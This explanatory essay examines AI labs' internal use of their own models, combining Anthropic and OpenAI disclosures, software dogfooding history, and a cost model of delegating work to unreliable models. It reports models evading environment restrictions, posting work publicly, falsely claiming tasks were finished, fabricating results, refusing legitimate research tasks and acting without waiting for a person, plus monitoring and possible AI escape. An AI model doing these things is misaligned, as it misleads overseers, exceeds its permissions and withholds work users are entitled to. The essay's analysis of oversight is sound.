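# AI Laboratories as the First Users of Their Own Models

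## What it means for a lab to be its own first customer

A frontier AI laboratory, or frontier lab, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are examples. These companies sell access to their models and also use them heavily themselves. Their engineers write software with the newest model, their researchers run experiments with it, and it generates some of the training data for the next model. Software firms have long called this practice dogfooding, which means using your own product in daily work, partly to find its faults before customers do.

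Unlike an accounting package, which helps its maker little in writing the next one, a language model helps in building its successor. A lab can therefore benefit from a model, through faster research and stronger successors, without selling it. The lab also normally gets the model first. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company deployed Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model that February, internally before releasing it, as it had done with its other frontier models.

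### From training run to release

Claude Mythos Preview, the successor to Opus 4.6, is a convenient example because Anthropic published the dates. A model first learns from a very large body of text. The developer then trains it further, in part by having it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed, until it behaves as a useful assistant. Along the way, the developer saves copies called snapshots. Each snapshot is a complete working model, though later ones will behave differently, so staff can use one before the final version exists.

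Anthropic previously let its staff use a new model as soon as tests run during training showed that a snapshot was ready. It added a step for Mythos Preview because early results had pointed to unusually strong capabilities, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), a developer's report on a model's tests, observed behaviour and risks. For 24 hours, the company kept the first usable version out of its agentic tools, which let a model act over many steps, for example by running code. During that time, a team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments, including one that replayed a week of real internal coding requests through the new model. Research leadership reviewed the findings and lifted the block, and Anthropic opened an early version to its staff on 24 February 2026.

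The next stage was pilot use, in which staff or a few partners do real work with a model before its release, partly as a test. Anthropic gathered informal reports from employees, ran automated checks on records of their sessions, and adjusted the model's training at several points in response to its findings, which included a few dozen significant incidents. Some outside partners also had early versions, on a small scale.

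The arrangement that began on 24 February is generally called internal deployment, which means making a model available for real work only to the organisation that built it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes deployment from development, in which a tool exists but is not yet operational. A snapshot that researchers only run through benchmarks is still in development, but it is internally deployed once the company uses it to repair faults in its own software. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) also requires that access or use belong exclusively to the developing organisation. Practice does not fit this requirement neatly, since Anthropic's pilot partners were outsiders and staff keep using a model after it goes on sale. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026)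 addresses the second problem by using the term "internal use", which also covers released models that staff run with greater capabilities, wider access or fewer filters.

Release is when people outside the company get the model in the ordinary way, and it comes in degrees. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, exactly six weeks after opening it to staff. It offered the model only to selected partners, and only for cybersecurity work, because it judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general sale. There were roughly 50 partners at first, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that the company would add about 150 organisations. Anthropic released the next model in two configurations, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Mythos line has stayed restricted, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only a small set of vetted organisations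 had access to version 5.1.

Six weeks is a moderate gap between internal use and public release. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for about six months before its public launch in 2023. Delaney and colleagues think the gap has since shrunk, citing three weeks of safety testing for GPT-5. But they concede in a note that three weeks is how long METR, an outside evaluator, had the model. OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer, so the figure is weak evidence of a trend. Some models are used internally with no planned release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covers an August risk report in which Anthropic disclosed a model that its staff use heavily and that it does not currently intend to release. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains in the ordinary course of research, so evidently even an exploratory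 model can be used heavily inside the company.

### The work that models do inside

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the system card, states that staff use Mythos Preview across research, model training, security and deployment safeguards, sometimes with a person closely involved and sometimes without. Software development is probably the largest use. Models write about 90 percent of Anthropic's code, according to an estimate by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted by Kwon and Casper. Models also help review proposed changes before they enter the company's codebase.

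A machine learning experiment is mostly code, so an agent can write a training script, start it on the company's machines, read the results, change something and run it again. Anthropic confirms that it runs Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent, including in applications that use computing resources.

Models also produce training data, called synthetic data to distinguish it from data collected from people. Anthropic lists data "generated by other models" among the training data for Mythos Preview, so older models contributed to the new one before any employee used it.

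Labs also use models to judge other models. Mythos Preview produced far more text during training than researchers could read, so Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts and had Opus 4.6 summarise them and rate each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. Researchers then read the summaries and some of the transcripts behind them. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audits, one model plays a user and tries to draw out bad behaviour, and another grades the conversation. When Anthropic audited a variant of Opus 4.6 that it had trained to refuse less, Opus 4.6 graded the conversations.

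Some mistakes in these jobs take longer to notice than others. Broken code often fails the same day, but a bad batch of synthetic data or an overly lenient grader can affect the next model. Delaney and colleagues warn that deliberate corruption of either could compound over time and be hard to detect.

### How the internal version differs from the sold one

Developers train the models they sell to refuse harmful requests, and they add classifiers, programs that scan the traffic and block dangerous material. They can remove some of these safeguards for internal use. Kwon and Casper write that frontier companies often use "helpful-only" versions, designed to comply with any request, for research. Stix and colleagues expect pressure towards weaker safeguards inside companies because safeguards often reduce capability somewhat, though they acknowledge that they are speculating because public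 information is lacking.

Anthropic reports that it makes a reduced-refusal variant when it tests each production model. It uses these variants to measure dangerous capabilities, produce training data for classifiers, and simulate users who know a dangerous subject well. It does not generally use them in Claude Code, its coding tool, or for ordinary advice. In their daily work, Anthropic's engineers are therefore probably using a model that refuses requests much as the version sold to customers does.

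The safeguards around a model may differ between a lab's staff and its customers. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic writes that its generally released models ship with classifiers, that some organisations test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards, and that it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The need for these controls suggests that such accidents are possible. Safeguards can also vary with how a person reaches the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors, rather than staff, used models without these filters from May 2025 to April 2026, while the company was running the same filters elsewhere.

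Internal and customer-facing systems differ more in access than in refusal. A customer's chatbot cannot run code on the developer's own servers. According to Kwon and Casper, an internal research agent may read the private codebase, write to the experimental part of it and launch training runs, and an employee with the right permissions may rewrite the agent's standing instructions or connect it to other models. When Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025, there was no public evidence about what any particular lab allowed. A year later, Anthropic stated that Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls, which determine who or what may enter each system. It added that the model still had the opportunity to perform most of the harmful actions Anthropic had considered, and that it could not rule out any of its risk scenarios based on access limits alone.

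The internal version also keeps changing. Customers who build products on a model want it to stay the same, so developers sell numbered versions and announce new ones. Kwon and Casper point out that this doesn't apply internally, where a lab can retrain a model on its own data, fork it or connect it to other systems without any natural point at which to stop and test again. For example, the version of Mythos Preview that staff received in February was not the one that partners received in April. Unless otherwise stated, the evaluations in the system card are of the final snapshot, so for part of those six weeks employees were relying on models that the headline results do not describe. Similarly, when Anthropic surveyed 16 technical staff about Opus 4.6, some of the use they reported on was of versions other than the final one.

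### The argument from the market, and what it lacks here

One argument holds that commercial pressure should push developers towards trustworthy models, whether or not they care about safety for its own sake. Suppose a firm buys access to a model to maintain its software. If the model reports a repair it never made, or deletes files nobody asked it to touch, the firm loses time and money. The firm will discover at least some of these failures, and it will then complain, insist on paying less, or switch to another developer. To win back the lost revenue, the first developer must train models that do what their users intend, which is a large part of what safety researchers want as well.

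Stix and colleagues accept a version of this argument. They write that companies have real incentives to make a model safe and reliable before wide release, because doing so improves their reputation and makes the product more useful to customers, but that these incentives are weaker for internal deployment. Even where there are customers, the argument covers only failures that the customer notices and is harmed by. A customer who wants help with a fraud is well served by a model that does exactly what he intends. Where the argument does apply, it depends on a series of specific steps, several of which are missing when the builder is also the buyer.

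An arm's-length customer is independent of the seller and can refuse the product, complain publicly or go elsewhere. When a lab adopts its own model, the organisation inspecting the model also made it and is waiting to use it. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was serious, but the people who ran it and the people who acted on it worked for the same company, and none of them was a buyer with a separate interest to protect.

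A lab also doesn't pay a price to use its own model. Outside customers have to decide whether the model is worth its price, failures included, and the seller learns from falling sales when they decide it no longer is. Internal use occupies chips that could be serving paying customers, but the lab doesn't lose a sale when a researcher loses an afternoon to a fabricated result. The loss appears, if at all, as slightly slower research, and nobody can observe how fast the research would otherwise have gone.

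According to Anthropic, its staff complained that early versions of Mythos Preview wrote dense, jargon-filled prose and refused some legitimate research tasks, and that even the final version would continue with a task when it should have waited for a person. But a company can keep its employees' complaints private. Kwon and Casper list ways outsiders learn about a product on sale, including user reports, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors, and observe that internal deployment produces none of these. The public knows what Anthropic's staff thought of Mythos Preview, and knows about Model 2, because Anthropic published the information.

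An employee who distrusts the newest model can perhaps switch to an older one from the same company. The company as a whole has fewer alternatives. To use a competitor's model on its most valuable code, it would have to send that code to the competitor, and the competitor's best model may not be for sale. Delaney and colleagues expect labs to become more reluctant to release models that materially speed up AI research, for fear of helping their rivals. That would leave each lab more dependent on its own models.

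Whether the loss of these links matters depends on what, if anything, replaces them, and there are three views on this. One is that internal use is a strict test, because a lab that relies on its own model suffers directly from the model's faults and has the skill to correct them. Another is that internal use rewards capability over trustworthiness, because a lab in a hurry will tolerate a model that sometimes misleads it if the research goes faster. The third is that internal use puts outsiders at risk, because people who never chose to use the model, and may not know it exists, can be harmed when something goes wrong inside the lab.

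## The case that internal use is a strict test

The labs consider having staff use a new model one of the better ways to find its faults. Engineers and researchers at a lab know how models tend to fail, and they give a new one harder problems than most customers would. They work on the company's systems, so the company can record every session and review it if something looks odd. Anyone who notices a fault can tell the people still training the model. If the fault is serious, the company can withdraw access within hours, because no customer has yet built a product on the model.

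OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes this case from experience. OpenAI had trained a model to work alone for very long periods and allowed limited, monitored use inside the company. The model did things that OpenAI's tests had not covered, such as working around the restrictions on its environment, and OpenAI suspended access.

Evaluations cover only situations that somebody thought of in advance, usually with existing models in mind, so using a model internally for real work can expose behaviour they miss. OpenAI's earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, so there was little reason to test what a model might do after an hour of trying to get past one. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers must therefore combine testing with limited use, close monitoring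 and the ability to pause or reverse a deployment. It still calls testing before deployment essential. Internal use also improves the tests, since each failure can become a new one.

OpenAI did turn the failures into new tests. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and it trained the new model to do better. It built a monitor that evaluates the whole sequence of actions rather than each one separately, and can pause a session and alert the user. Then it replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported in July that it had observed no serious circumvention in several weeks.

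Tests clearly miss some problems, but OpenAI offers less evidence that its repairs worked. It doesn't say how many sessions it monitored, how many incidents it found or how many the new safeguards missed. The replay was an easy test because it used the kind of failure that the safeguards were built to catch. OpenAI also concedes in a footnote that the model does not always repeat a misaligned action on a second run. More importantly, OpenAI claims that improving the model's results on tests derived from real incidents made it safer in actual use. If that is true in general, it strongly supports internal deployment, but OpenAI gives no figures for it.

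The argument justifies only limited and monitored internal use, which is much less than giving the newest model to the whole staff with broad permissions. OpenAI presents internal use as an early stage of what it calls iterative deployment, in which the company learns from a small group before expanding access. The reasons for extending access to staff after testing also apply to extending it to outsiders, who will use the model in situations that the staff did not.

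### A product without customers

Software companies have made the same argument for decades, and their experience gives some idea of how far to trust it. The phrase "eat your own dog food" became popular at Microsoft. In GeekWire's *Eat your own dog food*, the former Microsoft executive Paul Maritz credits it to a colleague, Jim Harris, who would lean back after a presentation and ask whether the dogs would eat the dog food. Harris was asking about customers, but Maritz applied the phrase to Microsoft's own staff. He ran LAN Manager, a networking product that had no customers and was struggling against its rival Novell. In a 1988 email, which The New Republic gives as the first recorded use, he told a colleague that they would have to eat their own dog food and test the product themselves. Another manager, Brian Valentine, set up an internal server named "dogfood", and people kept using the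 word.

The practice began at Microsoft as a substitute for customers the company didn't have, and later became a routine step before release. Raymond Chen (2011), in *Microspeak*, explains that the Windows team installed recent builds of Windows on its own computers and on a busy file server, while the team behind Exchange, Microsoft's email server, moved all its members onto a recent build of Exchange. The Windows division ran its email on unfinished Exchange, which ran on unfinished Windows. Occasionally one exposed a bug in the other, and the whole division couldn't send email until somebody had investigated. Chen thinks this was worth the frustration, because the purpose was to find such problems before customers did.

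### Windows NT

The best-known example of dogfooding is Windows NT, the operating system from which current versions of Windows descend. Microsoft began it in 1988 and released it in 1993. Zachary (1993), in *Climbing the Peak*, reported on the project for the *Wall Street Journal* shortly before release. Dave Cutler, an experienced and bad-tempered programmer, was then leading about 200 developers and testers working on 4.3 million lines of code.

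At first, the team wrote NT on computers running OS/2, an operating system that Microsoft had developed with IBM. In February 1991, Cutler began to insist that they use NT itself. In *Dave Cutler Talks NT, Cairo, and More*, he recalls that the team couldn't wait to get off OS/2, which he describes as abysmal.

Each morning, a few engineers combined everyone's latest changes into a complete version of the system, known as a build, and the programmers installed it and did their work on it. Most projects at the time did this only occasionally. If a programmer submitted a faulty change on Monday, Tuesday's build contained it, and colleagues' computers might crash. They complained immediately. The programmer was running the same build and knew he was holding up everyone else, so he couldn't wait for a customer to report the fault before fixing it.

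jmmv.dev's *Windows NT* (2023), an engineer's review of *Showstopper*, the book that Zachary went on to write about the project, puts the general point in terms of incentives. Developers who don't regularly use an operating system have little reason to discover and fix certain kinds of bug. The reviewer had himself run unfinished versions of two other systems for years, and found their infrequent crashes annoying. He suspects that the first versions of NT were far worse.

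In addition to using NT daily, Microsoft had testers run the new build every night on 200 computers under conditions rare in practice, such as reading and writing files continuously until morning. On a very good night, 2 percent of the machines failed. Programmers were pleased when the tests exposed mistakes, but they complained loudly when the testers seemed too brutal. Even Cutler, who believed that breaking a system was a good way to improve it, sometimes resisted the testers' advice because he thought they were too rigorous. The people who depended on NT every day therefore did not always want the strictest test of it. They also wanted the next build quickly, and the chief builder complained about "cowboy developers" who kept demanding one.

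Zachary reports that in the last week of April 1993, the team fixed 1,132 bugs and found 713 new ones serious enough to fix, a net improvement of 419. But he doesn't separate the bugs that programmers met in their daily work from those that testers or outside users found, so it is impossible to tell how much dogfooding contributed. Moskowitz, who worked in a group whose members all had to run the latest version of their own operating system, admits that he can't prove the practice improved the software. He did notice a modest benefit. When a user reported a fault, the group tended to believe it, usually because they had already run into it themselves. The case for dogfooding rests mostly on testimony of this kind and a plausible account of why it should work.

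The NT team also tolerated flaws that customers would not. Cutler had decided to make the system stable first and fast later. When potential customers tried NT, they told Bill Gates, Microsoft's chief executive, that it was too slow, needed too much memory and had not been shown to run their existing Windows programs. Microsoft gave the first test version to customers in October 1992. That December, Gates reminded the team's leaders that nothing bothers customers more than seeing a familiar program run more slowly than before. The head of testing said that Gates had in effect set their priorities for them. Microsoft's own engineers almost certainly knew that NT was slow, but speed became urgent only under pressure from outside.

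Compatibility was a similar problem. NT's programmers presumably spent most of their time in programming tools, so they were unlikely to discover that a popular desktop publishing program wouldn't print. Microsoft assigned a separate team to test and adapt 200 Windows programs, and in early May 1993 it still rated a fifth of them no better than "OK". According to jmmv.dev, the breakthrough came when a developer wrote a tool that recorded the requests each program made to the system, so programmers could see what had gone wrong without a tester's help. From the start, AI labs can keep comparable records of what a model did in each session.

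### What 20,000 Google employees missed

NT's programmers at least knew about its main weaknesses. Google's internal users apparently didn't recognise a fault in Buzz, a social network that Google added to Gmail on 9 February 2010. To save people from having to build a list of friends, Buzz automatically connected them to the people they emailed and chatted with most, and these connections were public by default.

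MIT Technology Review's *A Steady Buzz of Changes* (2010) reports that Google had tested Buzz on 20,000 of its own employees and found no problems. It also describes a woman who wrote an anonymous blog about surviving rape and abuse by her ex-husband, and who found that Buzz had made him and his friends her followers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, later said that Google had received thousands of complaints from people worried about the disclosure of their contacts, who in some cases included ex-spouses, patients and employers.

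Google normally tested products on a somewhat wider group, a network of employees' friends and relatives called Trusted Testers. ITPro's *Google admits Buzz flaws, but says no one was hurt* reports that Todd Jackson, the product manager for Buzz, admitted to the BBC that the company had not used this network. Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, stressed that nobody had been hurt, though the woman with the blog might have disagreed. eWeek's *Google Buzz privacy backlash not anticipated, Google says* reports that another Google manager said he would not have predicted the outcome.

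The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, suggested that so many testers missed the problem because they were sophisticated users. Many of the necessary privacy options already existed, and Google's employees would review them carefully, whereas ordinary users relied on the defaults. A post on the Privacy Forum mailing list suggested that the company's culture was responsible, but called this speculation. Google employees shared a great deal of information with one another, so they may have overlooked how carefully other people keep parts of their lives separate.

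Internal testing may also have missed the fault for a simpler reason. While only employees could use Buzz, they could follow only one another. An abusive former husband who worked somewhere else could not appear in anyone's list of followers until Google opened the service to the public. If so, Google could have doubled the number of internal testers without finding the fault, because the conditions that produced it did not yet exist.

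Testing was not solely to blame, however, because Google wanted a busy network from the first day. Joseph Bonneau, a privacy researcher at Cambridge, told MIT Technology Review that people would not have wanted to use Buzz if Google had launched it with prominent warnings. Yahoo had tried a similar opt-in network, and most people ignored it. Dogfooding works best on faults that the company already wants to fix. Google chose the automatic connections deliberately and they served its interests, so it might have overruled an employee who objected to them.

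Public release exposed the problem almost immediately and put pressure on Google that employees' use of Buzz had not. Within days Google stopped connecting people automatically and began to suggest connections that they could decline. But Bonneau observed that nothing could undo the first week's disclosures. In 2011 Google agreed to settle FTC charges of deceptive practices, without admitting that it had broken the law, and accepted independent privacy audits every two years for 20 years.

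### How staff differ from customers

The NT and Buzz cases suggest four differences between a company's staff and its customers. Staff are more skilled, so they avoid or work around faults that would defeat other people. They need different things from the product. They tolerate more failures, partly because they expect them in unfinished software and partly because they want the project to succeed. They also face different harms, as the case of the woman with the blog shows.

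Coding Horror's *The Difficulty of Dogfooding* argues that the value of using your own product depends on the product. The programmers who write a programming tool are the ideal people to test it. But developers are highly unrepresentative of the users of software aimed at people without technical skills, and following developers' preferences may even make that software worse.

Adding more staff doesn't solve the problem. If a fault affects one person in 5,000, the probability that a random sample of 20,000 members of the public includes at least one affected person is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^20,000, or about 98 percent. But if the fault arises only in circumstances that no employee is in, employees have no chance of finding it, however many take part.

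Staff can also lose their sense of what a good product would be like. In *Eating Your Own Dog Food* (*IEEE Software*, 2006), as quoted by Buytaert in *Excessive dogfooding and zealotism*, Harrison warns that engineers who use only their own company's tools tend to carry over the tools' faults, because they may not realise that an alternative exists. New recruits who know better come under pressure to agree that the company's approach is superior. One manager boasted to Harrison that for years nobody at the manager's firm had read anything that wasn't marked as the firm's own confidential material. Buytaert, who develops the website software Drupal and uses it himself, accepts the criticism but still favours dogfooding, because developers who use their own software have plenty of incentive to fix bugs. He recommends spending some time with rival systems. AI labs differ in how freely their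 researchers can do this.

### Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suited this kind of testing. Boris Cherny, an engineer at the company, began it as an internal prototype in late 2024. His colleagues started using it, and Anthropic released it to the public as a research preview in February 2025, describing it as already indispensable to its own team. That claim came from a product announcement, but the tool's later popularity among programmers suggests that the staff's enthusiasm was a fair guide to what customers would want.

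Claude Code met Coding Horror's condition almost perfectly, since programmers had built it for other programmers. It ran in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. This was natural for the people who made it but would have put off many others. A colleague who found it clumsy could explain why in technical terms, and Cherny's team could change it.

This success is better evidence about the tool than about the model inside it. Claude Code is largely ordinary software that passes instructions and files to a model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. If Claude Code displays a file wrongly, an engineer can find the line of code responsible. A better display may also help users notice when the model's output describes a check that was never run, but it does not remove the model's tendency to produce such false reports. Staff can find a coding agent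 useful even if it occasionally misleads them.

### What carries over to AI models

Some of the conditions that helped the NT team also exist in AI labs, and a few are stronger there. Labs keep far better records than Microsoft could in 1991. They can act on complaints while training is still under way, as Anthropic did when it adjusted Mythos Preview at several points during pilot use. Their staff rely on the models for real work, so faults disrupt that work. The objection that developers are not the intended audience doesn't apply when a lab intends a model mainly for its own research.

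A model's faults can be harder to notice than the crashes that NT's programmers saw in front of them. A model that fabricates a result may produce something that looks like success, and a busy researcher has often asked for help because checking the work would take too long. One of the failures that OpenAI describes was easy to interpret because the model had written, in its comments to the user and its reasoning, that it was evading a control. Without such a statement, someone would have had to infer the evasion from a long series of individually acceptable actions. Monitoring can partly compensate, which is why OpenAI gives it so much weight, but the strictness of the test then depends on the monitor as well as the staff.

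Internal use can also miss rare faults. If a model does something dangerous in one session out of a million, 100,000 internal sessions have only about a one in ten chance of including an example. That estimate also assumes that internal sessions resemble the ones in which the fault occurs. A lab's staff will use a coding agent extensively, but they are less likely to consult it during a mental health crisis or trust it on a subject they know nothing about. If the model is sold to the general public, a large part of its eventual use will therefore be almost untested.

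Repair is also less certain. A bug in NT was in a particular part of the code, so a programmer could change that part and check that the crash had gone away, although, as Zachary reports, fixes often produced new bugs. A model's behaviour comes from an enormous number of numerical values that training sets together, and nobody can identify and correct only the ones responsible for a fault. Developers instead train the model further and then estimate, from a sample of its behaviour, whether the fault has become less common, as OpenAI did with its replayed tasks. Success on those tasks is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out the same fault in situations outside the sample.

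Mistakes may also spread further. When a bug in Exchange stopped the Windows division's email, it disrupted Microsoft itself. During one of OpenAI's internal exercises, the model posted its work on a public website. OpenAI quickly took the post down, but other people had already seen it and used the method in their own work. The consequences were minor, but being able to withdraw access within hours helps less when an agent can do something irreversible in minutes.

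The most important difference is that Microsoft's and Google's products went on to face a less forgiving test from customers. Microsoft's staff used NT to prepare it for people who could refuse to buy it, and those people found serious weaknesses. Google's customers found the fault in Buzz within days. Most models also reach customers eventually, but Anthropic has no current plan to release its Model 2. Its staff may be the only users it ever has, with no customers to report the faults that staff overlook or decide to put up with.

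## The case that internal use rewards capability more than trustworthiness

A lab's staff may notice a fault in their model and decide to put up with it. This can be rational, because if a model does a day's work in minutes, an engineer can throw away several bad attempts for every good one and still save time. The lab may then have more reason to raise its models' success rate than to make them honest about their failures, even if its staff are careful and know about the faults. The strength of this incentive depends largely on who bears the consequences of failures that nobody catches.

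### The steps of the argument

A lab that uses its own models gains research progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's gains from using its Claude models mostly in terms of code written, experiments run and staff time saved. A company that wants more of these things will train its models to produce them. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI systems are especially good at AI research because companies are trying so hard to make them good at it. A model that fabricates results slows research down, so research progress also gives the lab some reason to want honesty, but only to the extent that dishonesty causes delay.

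Staff can limit the delay by checking the model's work and trying again. Anthropic reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago. On the most open-ended tasks, 76 percent of sessions succeeded without correction in May 2026. But a Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, so a session with a fault that both the user and the judge missed presumably counted as a success.

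A skilled user can make good use of a model they don't trust. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt describes how Claude Opus 4.5 often stopped early on large tasks and claimed to have finished. He gave it a checklist to complete before stopping, had it call a second model to review its work, and added a program that let it stop only after it had declared the checklist complete. The model sometimes declared this falsely. He closed one loophole after another until the system mostly worked, though the work took longer and the results were bloated. Greenblatt doesn't work at Anthropic, so he couldn't have the model retrained. Anthropic's own engineers could ask for that, but a workaround will often be quicker.

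Some of the harm from an unnoticed fault falls on people outside the lab. When Anthropic reviewed past incidents on claude.ai, its public website, it found that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. These incidents show that mistakes made inside a lab can get past its checks and reach its customers, though they are not evidence about the faults of models, because the company's engineers had written the code. People who are not customers may also be at risk. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* points out that a carmaker's prototype cannot hit a pedestrian while it stays on the company's grounds, but an AI system might get out.

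On this argument, the lab will put most of its effort into capability, and will work on its models' honesty only as far as their dishonesty harms the lab itself.

Several people hold parts of this view. Kwon and Casper write that companies can accept the risks of weaker safeguards in return for better performance when the users are their own employees. They also think the competitive advantage from automating scarce expertise is too valuable for companies to give up. But neither they nor Greenblatt makes the full argument, which this section reconstructs by linking checking and retrying to harms that fall on others, and those harms to what the lab chooses to train for.

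Greenblatt comes closest to making this case. He expects labs to fix the faults that are easy to notice and measure reasonably quickly, because those faults get in the way of research and sales. He is more sceptical that they will fix the rest. In one of the futures he considers, labs concentrate on measures of research progress that are easy to check, and their models become so good at improving these that the labs can automate AI research anyway. The models would then behave no better on work that is hard to check, including much safety research. A November post on the Redwood Research blog cites OpenAI's disclosure that its Astra model consistently does worse on safety tasks than on capabilities tasks. This fits Greenblatt's concern, but safety tasks may simply be harder.

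He is not especially pessimistic about incentives, which he thinks "don't solve the problem but might help a bunch". He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that the misbehaviour he describes will be much rarer within a year on tasks like his own. But he thinks similar problems will very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about the quality of the work.

### An illustration: when delegation pays

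As a hypothetical example, suppose a researcher needs a program that would take her 8 hours to write by hand. Describing it to a model and checking the result takes her 1 hour per attempt. Assume for now that she catches every failure and keeps trying until the model succeeds.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, she needs 1/p attempts on average. With c hours per attempt, her expected time is c/p. Delegation pays when this is less than H, the time the task takes by hand:

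c/p < H, or equivalently p > c/H

Here c/H is 1/8, so delegating saves her time on average if the model succeeds more than one time in eight. If it succeeds half the time, she spends an average of 2 hours instead of 8. The threshold is the same if she gives up after a fixed number of failures and writes the program herself, because each attempt takes c hours and has probability p of saving her H hours.

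The formula comes from Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks. They add the model's running time to the time an expert needs to review its work, then divide by the rate at which experts prefer the model's work to a human professional's. Across 220 tasks, the work took an average of 404 minutes to do by hand and 109 minutes to review. The models ran for only a few minutes, so a model had to win about 27 percent of its comparisons to break even. GPT-4o won 12.5 percent, and they estimated that trying it first would slow experts down. Another model, o4-mini, won 29.1 percent and would have saved them a little time. Newer models do much better, but these two show how much review time matters. GPT-4o would have broken even if running it and reviewing its work had taken an eighth as long as doing the task by hand.

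An outside buyer with the same 8-hour task has to explain systems the model has never seen and then find someone qualified to check the result, so each attempt takes 4.25 hours. Delegation saves time only if the model's success rate is above 4.25/8, or about 53 percent. With a model that succeeds half the time, the buyer would spend 8.5 hours on average, so writing the program by hand would be faster.

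The same model therefore saves the researcher three-quarters of her time and is useless to the buyer. A lab that can easily check a model's work can benefit from it well before the model is reliable enough to sell to such a buyer. Not every buyer is at this disadvantage. A software company with good automated tests may be able to check a program as quickly as the lab can.

### Costs the lab bears and costs it passes on

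Suppose the researcher misses 5 percent of failures instead of catching them all, and the model succeeds half the time. In 1,000 attempts, the model produces 500 good results and 500 bad ones. She catches 475 of the bad ones and accepts the other 25, so about 4.8 percent of the 525 results she accepts are bad.

Each accepted result takes her an average of 1.9 hours, including failed attempts. If each bad result eventually takes 200 hours to fix, this adds 0.048 × 200, or about 9.5 hours, per accepted result, for an expected total of about 11.4 hours. Delegation therefore doesn't save her time, assuming that work done by hand would have contained no such faults.

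But the lab may not bear all the harm from a bad result. It may have to rerun experiments, waste computing time, and delay its next model, but its customers suffer the outages, and outside researchers may spend months building on a false result. If the lab bears a quarter of the harm, it loses 50 hours per bad result, and delegating takes an expected 1.9 + 2.4, or about 4.3, hours of its time. This is a little over half the time the task takes by hand, so the lab delegates. Other people lose the remaining 7.1 hours, and the researcher who delegated the task may never hear about it.

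In general, let s be the share of failures that pass the check, D the total harm from each bad result in hours, and b the share of that harm that the lab bears. Then the lab's expected cost per accepted result is:

[c + b(1 − p)sD] / [p + (1 − p)s]

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) divides the time a tool saves by the extra bad results it lets through to find the break-even defect cost, the point at which the decision changes. In the example, delegation saves 6.1 hours and adds 0.048 bad results per task, so the break-even cost is 128 hours. Anyone who bears less than that for each bad result gains from delegating. The lab bears 50 hours, so it gains, even though the total harm of 200 hours makes delegation a bad idea overall. It would gain even if it bore 60 percent of the harm.

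The lab also decides how carefully to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models companies that deploy AI agents and bear only a fraction of the harm the agents cause. Each company adds checking until the next unit costs as much as the company's share of the harm it prevents. The smaller that share, the less the company checks, and at zero it doesn't check at all. The model covers companies in general, but a lab using its own agents would face the same choice. Suppose the researcher could spend a second hour on each attempt, and this would cut the proportion of failures that pass from 5 percent to 1 percent. The full cost would fall from 11.4 hours to 5.9, but the lab's own cost would rise slightly, from 4.3 hours to 4.5, so the lab would have no reason of its own to spend the extra hour.

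Better AI may not solve this problem. In Lijo's model of checking, a worker who checks the sensible amount lets faults through at a rate that depends on how hard they are to find and how much harm they do, not on how often the AI makes them. When the AI improves, the worker checks less, so the work gets faster but just as many faults get through. Once the AI is so good that checking isn't worthwhile, further improvements do reduce the faults.

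In Lijo's example, a fault takes 5 minutes on average to find, 10 minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if it escapes. The resulting fault rate is 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85 percent. If the worker counts only a quarter of the 600 minutes, the rate rises to 5/(150 − 10), or about 3.6 percent, which is about four times as many faults. Lijo shows that the exact figures change under other assumptions about how quickly people find faults.

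### Would the lab choose capability?

The example shows that a lab will use a model that is bad for others, but not that it will prefer a more capable model to a more trustworthy one. We can see what the lab would want to improve by comparing two changes to the model. One raises its success rate from 50 to 75 percent. The other keeps the success rate at 50 percent but makes every failure obvious, perhaps because the model now reports its failures honestly. The table gives the expected number of hours spent per accepted result.

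| Model | Everyone's costs | Lab bears a quarter of the harm | Lab bears a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.4 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Success rate of 75 percent | 4.6 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Every failure obvious | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If we count the time everyone loses, improving honesty saves 9.4 hours, compared with 6.8 for raising the success rate. A lab that bears a quarter of the harm would find the two almost equally valuable. A lab that bears a tenth would prefer capability, which saves it 1.2 hours, compared with 0.9 for honesty. With these numbers, the lab's preference changes when its share is about a fifth.

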